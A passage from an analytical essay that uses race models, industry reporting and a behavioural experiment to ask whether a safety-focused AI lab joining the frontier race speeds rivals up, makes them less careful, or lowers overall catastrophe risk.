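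A leader that thinks the danger is great may pause anyway, and its rival could exploit this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this situation "Subversion". They model two states that can either pause or race, where a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. In one such case, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause or both race, but 62 per cent if it pauses while the other races. By their formulas, the leader still prefers to pause if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The state that is behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and its rival races, so the leader's caution makes the rival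 more likely to win. The model ends when one state succeeds, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real loser might go on to build its own system.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more encouraging result. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains it, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down in response. A careful lab might be better placed than others to make such a commitment, but rivals would have to believe it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause, so rivals would have reason to doubt another such promise.

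An agreement would also lower the risk if OpenAI or Google were in front, and the incumbents could have reached one without the careful lab. Joining the race therefore lowers the risk in this way only if it makes an agreement more likely or stricter. The careful lab's lead might do that, because an offer to stop is worth more from the lab that others are chasing. But its entry also adds another company that has to agree, keep its word and let the others check that it does.

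## How much sooner the race ends

In the worked model, a fifth lab cuts the average wait from five years to four even if nobody else works harder, because it adds another chance of an early finish.

Each additional lab shortens the race by less than the one before it. A single lab with an arrival rate of 0.05 per year takes 20 years on average to finish. Adding a second equal lab cuts that average by ten years, while the fifth lab cuts it by one year and the tenth by less than three months. OpenAI had few serious rivals in 2015, so its entry could shorten the race more than Anthropic's could in 2021.

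These figures assume, as Loury did, that the labs' luck is independent. If five labs follow the same recipe and wait for the same generation of chips, they will finish at about the same time, and the fifth will make little difference to when the race ends. The leading labs are only months apart on public tests, which suggests they share much of their luck. A saving of a whole year is probably too high an estimate for a lab that does what the leaders do, but more plausible for one that tries something different.

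Incumbents may also change their own pace when a rival arrives, but the standard models disagree on whether they speed up or slow down. In Loury's model, each firm pays for all its research at the start. Another rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its research, so each firm spends less, although the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) assumes instead that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Another rival then also lowers the expected cost, because the race will probably be shorter, and each firm spends more. AI labs pay in both ways, since they sign contracts for data centres years ahead but can raise salaries at once. *Innovation and product market concentration* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2017) extends Lee and Wilde's model and finds that total research spending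 rises with the number of firms when research is productive and the innovation is large. AI seems to meet both conditions, so incumbents are more likely to speed up than to slow down.

### Where the entrant gets its chips, money and staff

An entrant speeds up the race less if it uses resources the incumbents would have used. *Displacement*, d, is the amount by which the incumbents' combined arrival rate falls for each unit of arrival rate the entrant adds. If d is 1, the total rate stays at 0.2 and the average wait stays at five years. The entrant with c = 15 per cent then lowers the risk from 20 to 17.5 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent if d is 0. If the incumbents speed up in response to the entrant, d is negative.

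Even an entrant that takes all its resources from rivals can make the race faster. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out the usual assumption in patent-race models, that a firm's arrival rate rises with its spending but with diminishing returns. Suppose the rate rises with the square root of spending, and four equal labs each lose a fifth of their resources to a newcomer. Each of the four becomes 11 per cent slower, but the five together are 12 per cent faster than the four were. The average wait falls to about four and a half years.

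Adding a lab can instead delay the end of the race if training a leading model takes a large minimum of computing power. Loury allowed for a range of low spending in which doubling a firm's budget more than doubles its speed. In that range, dividing the same chips among more labs slows everyone down.

Chips are scarce. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to economise. In such a market, a lab that gets more chips leaves fewer for others, but those others are not necessarily labs in the race.

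Google's deals with Anthropic are the most important case, because Google rents its own AI chips, called TPUs, to a company that competes with Gemini. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), an article for Tencent's technology news service, summarises the view of analysts at SemiAnalysis that Google's cloud division won a fight with its Gemini division over computing power. If the analysts are right, Anthropic has some chips that Gemini's researchers would otherwise have used, and displacement is high.

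Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a different account in October, saying that DeepMind's frontier research gets computing power first, even though this can limit cloud sales (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). If so, the chips Anthropic rents would otherwise go mainly to Google's other customers, and displacement is low. Pichai had reason to reassure DeepMind's researchers. But SemiAnalysis also put Google's chance of regaining the lead at close to zero, and Gemini 4 has since made Google look more competitive than that.

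Chip supply also grows in response to orders. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that, to sell its TPUs, Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Some of that capacity would have come later, or not at all, without customers like Anthropic. Pichai said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a new lab probably competes for existing chips at first and later causes manufacturers to produce more. Displacement would therefore be high in the lab's early years and lower after that.

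A growing lab can also take chips from outside the race. Epoch AI finds that the frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI computing power, but that their share is growing. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025.

Money is easier to find than chips, so a lab that raises money is less likely to leave its rivals with less than a lab that buys chips. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion and its chip contracts at about $800 billion. Less than a third of the bill went to serving customers, and most of it went to research and development. Customers and investors who pay Anthropic are therefore helping to fund faster progress, and only some of them would have given the same money to OpenAI or Google.

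Experienced staff are the resource most likely to come from a rival. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps hiring Google's infrastructure experts, including its head of data-centre design. Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, an early member of OpenAI's chip team, in June. But Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU programme for nine years, was working in private equity when Anthropic recruited him, according to *谷歌TPU之父，被Anthropic连夜挖走了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Unlike Chan's move, Salek's brought an engineer back into the race without taking one from a rival.

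New labs often combine a rival's staff with new money. Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. 博阳 describes this as a repeat of what David Silver did a year earlier, when he left Google, raised billions from investors, including Google's own venture fund, and spent the money on chips rented from Google. Anthropic's founders also left an incumbent and raised money elsewhere. For a lab of this kind, d is probably between 0 and 1 before the incumbents react, but nobody has measured it.

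### How much a lab gains by waiting

Gan gives the most detailed account of how an extra lab changes the pace. Each lab in the model has its own chips, so a newcomer doesn't take any from the others. It speeds up the race only by making the others want to put more of their computing power into making AI more capable.

Gan adds up the danger in each month to get a *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The 75 per cent risk with three labs corresponds to H = 1.39. The *value of a month* is the amount by which H falls if all the labs take one month longer. At the pace of three racing labs, it is 0.083, so another month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. In the worked model, a month's delay lowers an incumbent's risk from 30 to 29.75 per cent, so the fall in Gan's model is roughly nine times as large.

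The labs still don't wait, because a lab that waits alone bears most of the cost and gets only part of the benefit. It will slow down only if the value of a month is above a hurdle:

Hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

N is the number of labs. In this formula, r is the discount rate, not the incumbents' risk. The labs value income 0.25 per cent less if it comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, k, is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market's main prize, and Gan sets it at 7.5 per cent. The prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain is p, which is one half when there are three labs.

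Suppose one of the three labs considers waiting a month while the others carry on. It produces a third of the total danger, so H falls by only a third of the value of a month. The lab loses 0.25 per cent because its income comes later, and 2.5 per cent because a rival is more likely to take the prize. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a third of the value of a month exceeds 2.75 per cent, so the hurdle for the full value of a month is about 8.3 per cent.

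| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Later income | r | 0.25 |
| Danger the lab ignores because it comes from slowing alone | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |

If one rule bound all three labs, only the first part would remain, because no lab would lose ground to another and the rule would account for all the danger. The labs would then put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 6 per cent.

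With two labs, the hurdle is 5 per cent, and each lab uses 11 per cent of its computing power for capability research. A third lab raises the hurdle to 8.3 per cent and the research share to 50 per cent. This shortens the period from 27.7 to 18 months and raises the risk from 53 to 75 per cent. The period shrinks by only about a third because the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Slower labs do more of their research later, when they have more chips.

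### Leaving the race and never joining it

These results seem to let us compare a lab that leaves the race with one that never joined. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. With only two labs from the start, the risk is 53 per cent. Stopping would therefore undo 18 of the 22 percentage points of risk that joining added.

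But Gan adjusts the danger from each lab's system to the number of labs, so that the total at a given pace stays the same. Each system poses half the danger when there are two labs and a third when there are three. When one of three labs nearly stops, almost all of its third disappears. By Gan's numbers, that alone would bring the risk down to 61 per cent even if the other labs didn't slow at all, so their slowing accounts for only the last four points, to 57. In the two-lab race, where the risk is 53 per cent, the two labs pose all the danger but race much less hard. Because the two figures have different causes, the gap between them doesn't measure how much risk a lab's past entry has permanently added.

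Gan also considers the case in which each lab's system is just as dangerous however many labs there are. The formula for that case gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four, so a third lab makes the others race only slightly harder and a fourth makes them ease off a little. The total risk still rises with every lab up to the fifth, but largely because each lab adds another dangerous system. Whether a newcomer mainly speeds up its rivals or mainly adds a danger of its own therefore depends on an untested assumption.

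### Why the labs go so fast

Three racing labs accept a 75 per cent risk, but they would choose 6 per cent if they decided together. Gan attributes the 69-point gap to the labs competing for the prize and each counting only a third of the danger it creates.

Without the contest, the risk would be 12 per cent. If each lab had to count all of its own danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 per cent. The contest explains 91 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if Gan removes it second. The order matters this much because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts a third of the danger responds to every reward for speed as if the reward were three times as large. Averaging the two orders, as in the worked model, attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

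If AI is less dangerous, most of the gap between racing and coordination comes instead from labs ignoring part of the danger they create. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 per cent rather than 75, a month is worth only 1.7 per cent and the gap shrinks to 21 points. The contest accounts for 69 per cent of that gap in one order and 20 per cent in the other, or 44 per cent on average.

A careful lab can ease the contest by not selling products, which leaves its rivals with one less competitor for customers. It has no similarly simple way to make those rivals take into account the danger they impose on others. Staying out of the market would therefore do the most to reduce the harm of joining the race if AI is very dangerous. But the lab would also lose the income that pays for its chips.

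### When more time lowers the risk

Delay helps only if people learn enough from it. In Gan's model, a slower race gives safety researchers longer to work before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangerous systems that already exist. For three racing labs, the extra knowledge from one more month lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8 per cent, while the longer exposure raises it by 2.6 per cent. If the same 75 per cent risk is spread over nine months instead of 18, each month of exposure is more dangerous, and the two figures become 11 and 6.4 per cent. On balance, an extra month then lowers the hazard by little more than half as much.

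Gan assumes that a month of safety research teaches researchers as much early in the race as late. If they learn much more once they have nearly human-level systems to study, as Anthropic argued in 2023, then losing an early month does less harm than losing a late one. A lab could in principle speed up the early stages and still lower the risk, provided it could slow the final one. But a leader that slows down alone keeps its lead for only a few months.

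The same argument suggests that a careful lab at the frontier could raise g, the rate of safety progress. For the entrant with c = 15 per cent, raising g from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the risk after entry from 19.3 to 18.75 per cent. The benefit of joining grows from 0.71 to 1.25 percentage points, so this modest improvement in safety research adds about three-quarters as much benefit as everything else the entrant does.

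Only discoveries that the lab's researchers wouldn't have made elsewhere count towards this improvement. Anthropic has done useful work, including its investigation of Mythos 5, which it published for others to learn from. But nobody knows the value of g, so nobody can say whether one company has raised it by a tenth.

Rivals may also offset part of the gain by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive in Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same pace. But because the race is now safer, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the higher rates of learning that Gan tests, the faster pace offsets between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. A similar loss in the worked model would leave the risk at about 18.9 per cent instead of 18.75.

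For the same reason, Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow the race. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the field?

In the worked model, an entrant with c = 15 per cent and an arrival rate of 0.05 lowers the risk as long as its entry brings the average finish forward by less than about 16 months. If c is 25 per cent, the limit is about seven months. The historical question is whether OpenAI or Anthropic brought the finish forward by more than that.

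Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 to avoid hurrying its rivals. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. If it had released Claude in 2022, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have started several months earlier.

But Anthropic's restraint could delay the rush only until someone else released a similar product. OpenAI, which had itself been founded for safety, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eight months after Anthropic had trained Claude. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up an early lead in the market, but it gives little reason to think that one lab can delay the race for long by waiting.

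The incumbents reacted quickly. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and decided in April to merge its two main AI research groups. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people eventually signed it, but the race continued. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who in August 2023 described a "FOMO", or fear of missing out, among companies that wanted generative AI for its own sake.

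Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it recognised that the release might speed up the field, and it asked forecasters how different release plans would affect the pace. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the acceleration.

A rival's release doesn't always make a company hurry. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. The first to release gains a larger market share, which can push both to release too early. But if the two systems are alike and testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. The reaction to ChatGPT looks much more like rushing than waiting. In the model, a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, which is realistic for a chatbot but not for a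 system that has already caused a catastrophe.

The labs have kept reacting to one another since. 博阳 reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, led Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. OpenAI overtook Gemini 23 days later, so it must already have done most of the work on its next model. The rivalry clearly affected when OpenAI released that model, but we can't infer from this how much sooner the company will build a far more powerful one.

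On the less damaging reading of this history, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly made products arrive sooner. SemiAnalysis credits Google with most of the basic discoveries behind today's language models, so the main ideas would have existed without either lab. Faster chips would also have made large models cheaper for whoever came next. Without them, Google might have released a chatbot a year or two later, but its researchers could have kept improving the models in the meantime, and the race might have ended only a few months later.

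On the other reading, the products let the whole field spend more. Before ChatGPT, no AI lab could show investors that people would pay for a chatbot on a huge scale. Afterwards, the labs raised far more money and used it to order chips. Most of Anthropic's computing bill now goes on research. Google had made the discoveries, but without a rival it had less reason to build ever larger models from them. If that spending would otherwise have come two years later, the race could easily end more than seven months sooner, and perhaps more than 16 months sooner.

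OpenAI's original plan to be open might have avoided some of this, though Yudkowsky thought it would accelerate everything. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. But if only one lab publishes, it helps its rivals without slowing them down.

The second reading is more convincing for the years since 2022, because the money visibly went from products into research. It counts more heavily against OpenAI, which started the commercial rush, than against Anthropic, which held back its first model and joined the market after the rush had begun. Anthropic has since become one of the largest buyers of chips, so its restraint in 2022 is weak evidence of its effect on speed now. If its safety gap is as large as 15 points, it may still have stayed within the limit of 16 months. If the gap is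 only five points, Anthropic's defenders would have to show that it shortened the race by less than seven months, and the evidence isn't good enough for that.

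## How a closer race changes the rivals' safety

A new competitor can also make the incumbents less careful, and a small change in their behaviour is enough to cancel the good that a careful lab does. In the worked model, the entrant with c = 15 per cent lowers the risk from 20 to 19.3 per cent if the incumbents' own risk stays at r = 30 per cent. If its arrival leads them to skip enough testing that r rises to 31.25 per cent, the benefit is gone:

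Risk after entry = (0.2 × 31.25% + 0.05 × 15%) / 0.35 = 20 per cent

If the entrant's example made the incumbents more careful and r fell by the same amount, to 28.75 per cent, joining would lower the risk by 1.43 points instead of 0.71. An entrant with c = 25 per cent, which would otherwise raise the risk, would then leave it unchanged.

Nobody could measure a change of 1.25 points in a real lab, but race models and experiments can suggest whether rivals are likely to become more or less safe, and under what conditions.

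### How teams trade safety for speed

The best-known model of labs cutting safety to win comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

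Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range m measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When m is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest, and when m is 4, it helps only a quarter as much as that move.

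Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research, where people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/m points, however many rivals it has. Each extra win is worth e × s to it. The cost is an extra point of disaster risk in the races it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one race in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

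s = m / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With e = m = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. With three teams, safety falls to one third and the risk rises to 67 per cent. Each team gains exactly as much from cutting corners as before, but it has less to lose from a disaster because it is less likely to win. Enmity and the number of teams are multiplied together in the formula, so lowering enmity from 1 to two thirds would exactly cancel the effect of the third team.

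If every team knows every capability, the most capable one always wins, and it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

Leader's safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = m = 1, the average lead falls from one third with two teams to one quarter with three, so the risk rises from 67 to 75 per cent. Here a closer race raises the risk directly, since each new team tends to narrow the gap between the top two teams.

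In the third case, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. Weak teams take risks and strong ones don't. At an enmity of one half, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when m is 1, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent when m is 4. With m at 4 and two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, and the winner is that weak in 14 per cent of races. With five teams the cutoff rises to 3, and the winner falls below it in 24 per cent of races. The overall risk still falls because a winner below the cutoff is usually only just below it, so it takes about half as much risk as such a winner does with two teams.

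| What teams know | Enmity (e) | Range (m) | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

In the table, extra teams appear harmful except where skill matters far more than cutting corners, and teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another. AI labs can test one another's released models within hours, so they are probably closer to the second row than to the first, although each hides its newest system.

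### When a safe team joins

All teams are alike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so an additional team can't improve the outcome by winning in place of a less careful one. The extension below, which is not in their paper, adds a more careful third team to two ordinary ones. It keeps the first case, in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and e = m = 1.

Suppose the newcomer is fully safe (s = 1) and its two rivals have s = 0.5. The newcomer then wins only if it is more than half a point more capable than both rivals, which happens in one race out of 24. If the rivals don't react, the risk falls from 50 to 47.9 per cent. If they react as they would to an ordinary third team and cut their safety to one third, the risk rises to 65.8 per cent, even though the newcomer could never cause a disaster itself. The newcomer's entry stops lowering the risk once the rivals'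 safety falls from 0.50 to about 0.48.

Rivals who understood how cautious the newcomer was would react less strongly. With e = m = 1, a team does best by setting its safety level equal to its own chance of winning. Two equal teams therefore each choose 0.50, and three equal teams choose 0.33. When a fully safe team takes a few wins from two ordinary ones, each ordinary team has a 48.1 per cent chance of winning and lowers its safety level to 0.481. The risk is then 49.9 per cent, so almost none of the benefit remains.

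Under this rule, every win the careful team takes from its rivals gives them less to protect, so they take more risk in the races they still win. The table also includes two other newcomers. One is half as dangerous as the ordinary teams were before it arrived, like the entrant with c = 15 per cent in the worked model. The other is fully safe but has a head start of half a point, which exactly offsets its extra caution as long as the rivals don't react.

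| Newcomer | Rivals' reaction | Rivals' safety | Newcomer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | – | 50.0% |
| Fully safe | None | 0.50 | 4.2% | 47.9% |
| Fully safe | Their best response | 0.48 | 3.7% | 49.9% |
| Fully safe | As to an ordinary team | 0.33 | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Half as dangerous | None | 0.50 | 14.1% | 46.5% |
| Half as dangerous | Their best response | 0.44 | 11.2% | 52.2% |
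| Fully safe, with a head start | None | 0.50 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Fully safe, with a head start | Their best response | 0.38 | 23.1% | 47.3% |

The half-as-dangerous newcomer lowers the risk by 3.5 points if its rivals don't respond and raises it by 2.2 points if they do. The strong, fully safe team lowers the risk even when its rivals respond, but their response removes more than four fifths of the reduction. These figures assume a harsh case in which every team thinks a safe victory by someone else is worthless. Teams that cared less about losing would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

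Rivals' beliefs about the newcomer matter as much as its actions. If all capabilities were public, a team known to be fully safe would put no pressure on anyone, and it would also never win. With e = m = 1, its score could never be above zero, and the leader already has to stay ahead of a runner-up that might drop every precaution. A lab that might drop its precautions to stay in contention has a real chance of winning, so its rivals have to guard against it. Anthropic's promise to delay holds only while it has a significant lead, so its competitors would be right to treat it as this kind of lab.

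### How much a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to a version in which two states race to build a dangerous military technology. The paper introduces a variable called *decisiveness*, which measures how reliably a lead in performance turns into victory. The weaker state often wins by luck when decisiveness is low, but never wins when it is unlimited.

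The paper gives a formula for the safety level each state chooses when neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The table applies this formula with enmity and the capability range both set to 1.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning when half a point ahead | Safety chosen | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.58 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |

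The last row is Armstrong and colleagues' result for two teams. In the first row, neither state cuts corners because doing so would barely improve its odds of winning, even though both consider losing as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, for most values of the other variables, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. They suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search among many ideas for one that works.

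By that test, a race in which every lab scales up the same kind of model is decisive, and a careful lab that joins with the same recipe puts heavy pressure on the others to cut corners. A lab that tries a different approach relies more on luck, so its rivals gain less by cutting corners to stay ahead of it. If the real race involves less luck than the worked model does, the worked model leaves out more of the harm from a closer race.

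Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Some states learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others learn that they are level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where luck matters little and the second reaction outweighs the first.

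States can also misjudge how close the race is. The paper cites Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. A new lab can likewise do some of its harm by making the incumbents believe that somebody is about to catch them. A lab that kept its capabilities secret to avoid speeding up the field might make this worse, because its rivals would have to guess how capable it was.

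Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous the more safety depends on the eventual loser's care as well as the winner's, because safety then becomes a shared good that each side leaves partly to the other. Safety depends on the losers too when several labs finish within months of one another and each lab's system can do harm.

### When rivals slow down in response

In the models discussed so far, rivals tend to respond to a newcomer by taking more risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe conditions under which a careful competitor leads rivals to take less risk.

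The three economists find that adding firms makes the race faster and less safe. They also identify a critical market size. Firms in a smaller market expect to gain from achieving AGI, but once the market exceeds that size, they expect to end up worse off and race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, told UChicago Harris that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if someone else caused a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

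A simplified version, built here from the same ingredients rather than taken from the paper, shows why the critical size matters. Each firm chooses how much risk of catastrophe to accept if it wins, and its speed rises in proportion to that risk. The winner of a safe race gets a prize. A catastrophe does the same harm to every firm, whoever causes it. A firm's best choice then has a short formula:

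Risk accepted = (prize − expected payoff) / (2 × (prize + harm))

A firm's expected payoff is what it stands to gain from the race, after allowing for the chance that another firm wins or causes a catastrophe. A firm with a higher expected payoff has more to lose, so it is more careful. As more firms join, each firm's expected payoff falls and it accepts more risk. The expected payoff reaches zero when the number of firms is 2 + prize / harm. If a catastrophe would be as bad for a firm as winning would be good, that number is three.

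Now a perfectly safe public lab joins the race, and the private firms get nothing if it wins. The table's assumptions are that the prize and the harm are equal, that firms discount future payoffs at 5 per cent a year, and that every 10 points of accepted risk add 0.05 to a firm's arrival rate. The public lab's arrival rate is 0.05.

| Private firms | Risk each accepts without the public lab | Risk each accepts with it | Overall risk with it |
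|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 22.1% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 26.1% |

Private firms become more careful when a public lab joins the race if they would get more from its victory than they expect from the race without it. A firm that expects to do well speeds up to protect its prize, while one that expects the race to leave it worse off slows down. A lab that promised to share its benefits widely could therefore make its rivals more careful even in a small market, where a lab that kept everything would make them less careful.

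In this example the public lab lowers the overall risk in every row, because it never causes a catastrophe and this example's model places no value on waiting. The worked model does value waiting, so it would also count the harm from finishing earlier. The rivals' reaction to the public lab changes the risk only slightly in either direction, and with five firms the change is just a fifth of a percentage point.

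For the same reason, caution can benefit an ordinary firm. In the row with two private firms and no public lab, each firm accepts a risk of 21.4 per cent. If one binds itself to 20 per cent, its rival's prospects improve, so the rival lowers its own risk to 21.0 per cent, and both firms are better off. But the commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would gain by speeding up again.

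In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh set a stricter condition for one firm to stop when another does. Even if a firm sees at once that its rival has stopped for good, it stops too only if the yearly chance of disaster is greater than the percentage by which continuing would raise its profits each year. If continuing would add 20 per cent a year to its profits, for example, it would stop only if it thought the chance of disaster was at least about 20 per cent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold during 2025. Revenue isn't profit, but a rival that cares only about its income would have to think disaster very likely before it gave up growth at anything like that rate.

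Money can also make firms safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical market size. The simplified version behaves the same way. Extra resources make good prospects better, which encourages care, and bad prospects worse, which encourages haste. Dziuda says the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

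Whether a careful entrant calms or alarms its rivals therefore depends on how they see their own future. The heads of the leading labs publicly talk as though they expect both a large prize and a serious danger. Investors have paid for the data centres on the assumption that the prize is worth having. If the companies agree, they are below the critical size and will treat a careful newcomer as another competitor for it.

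### How people behave in a simulated race

In models, labs calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did when they played the race themselves. The 340 participants who completed the experiment, all recruited online, each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by one step, while an unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff.

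The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe moves raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

These rules make complete safety easy to exploit. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player needs only one unsafe move to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, that move carries only a 6.7 per cent chance of losing everything, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 103.

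Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent would play more safely than those facing 60 per cent. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They later added a group with a 10 per cent maximum, which played unsafe more often than either of the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict how they played.

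The rival's last move was a much stronger predictor. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one, depending on which other factors the analysis included. The effect of position in the race was less clear. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out each player's first move. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, being ahead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. The evidence for the paper's title is therefore weaker than the evidence for its finding about rivals' moves.

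Even that finding needs some caution, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned tests had failed. Some of the apparent imitation may come from chance pairings of two people who were both reckless throughout the race. The planned analysis allows for such differences between pairs, and in it an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds by only 1.3, a result that narrowly missed significance.

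If people do copy their rivals, a careful competitor's safe moves make the other side's safe moves more likely, an advantage that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. But the competitor also gives up half a step each time its rival doesn't follow, and it soon has to choose between staying safe and staying in the race. A newcomer that narrows a comfortable lead may also give the leader less reason to ease off.

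The experiment doesn't show how much an extra lab changes behaviour, since every player had exactly one rival. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone, so the players were probably more careful than labs would be.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to as many as five players, using seven AI language models in place of people. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and changing how the game was presented, without changing its rules, could change their later moves. These results are better evidence of how difficult it is to use language models as test subjects than of how companies would respond to a new competitor.

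### Whether a careful lab raises its rivals' standards

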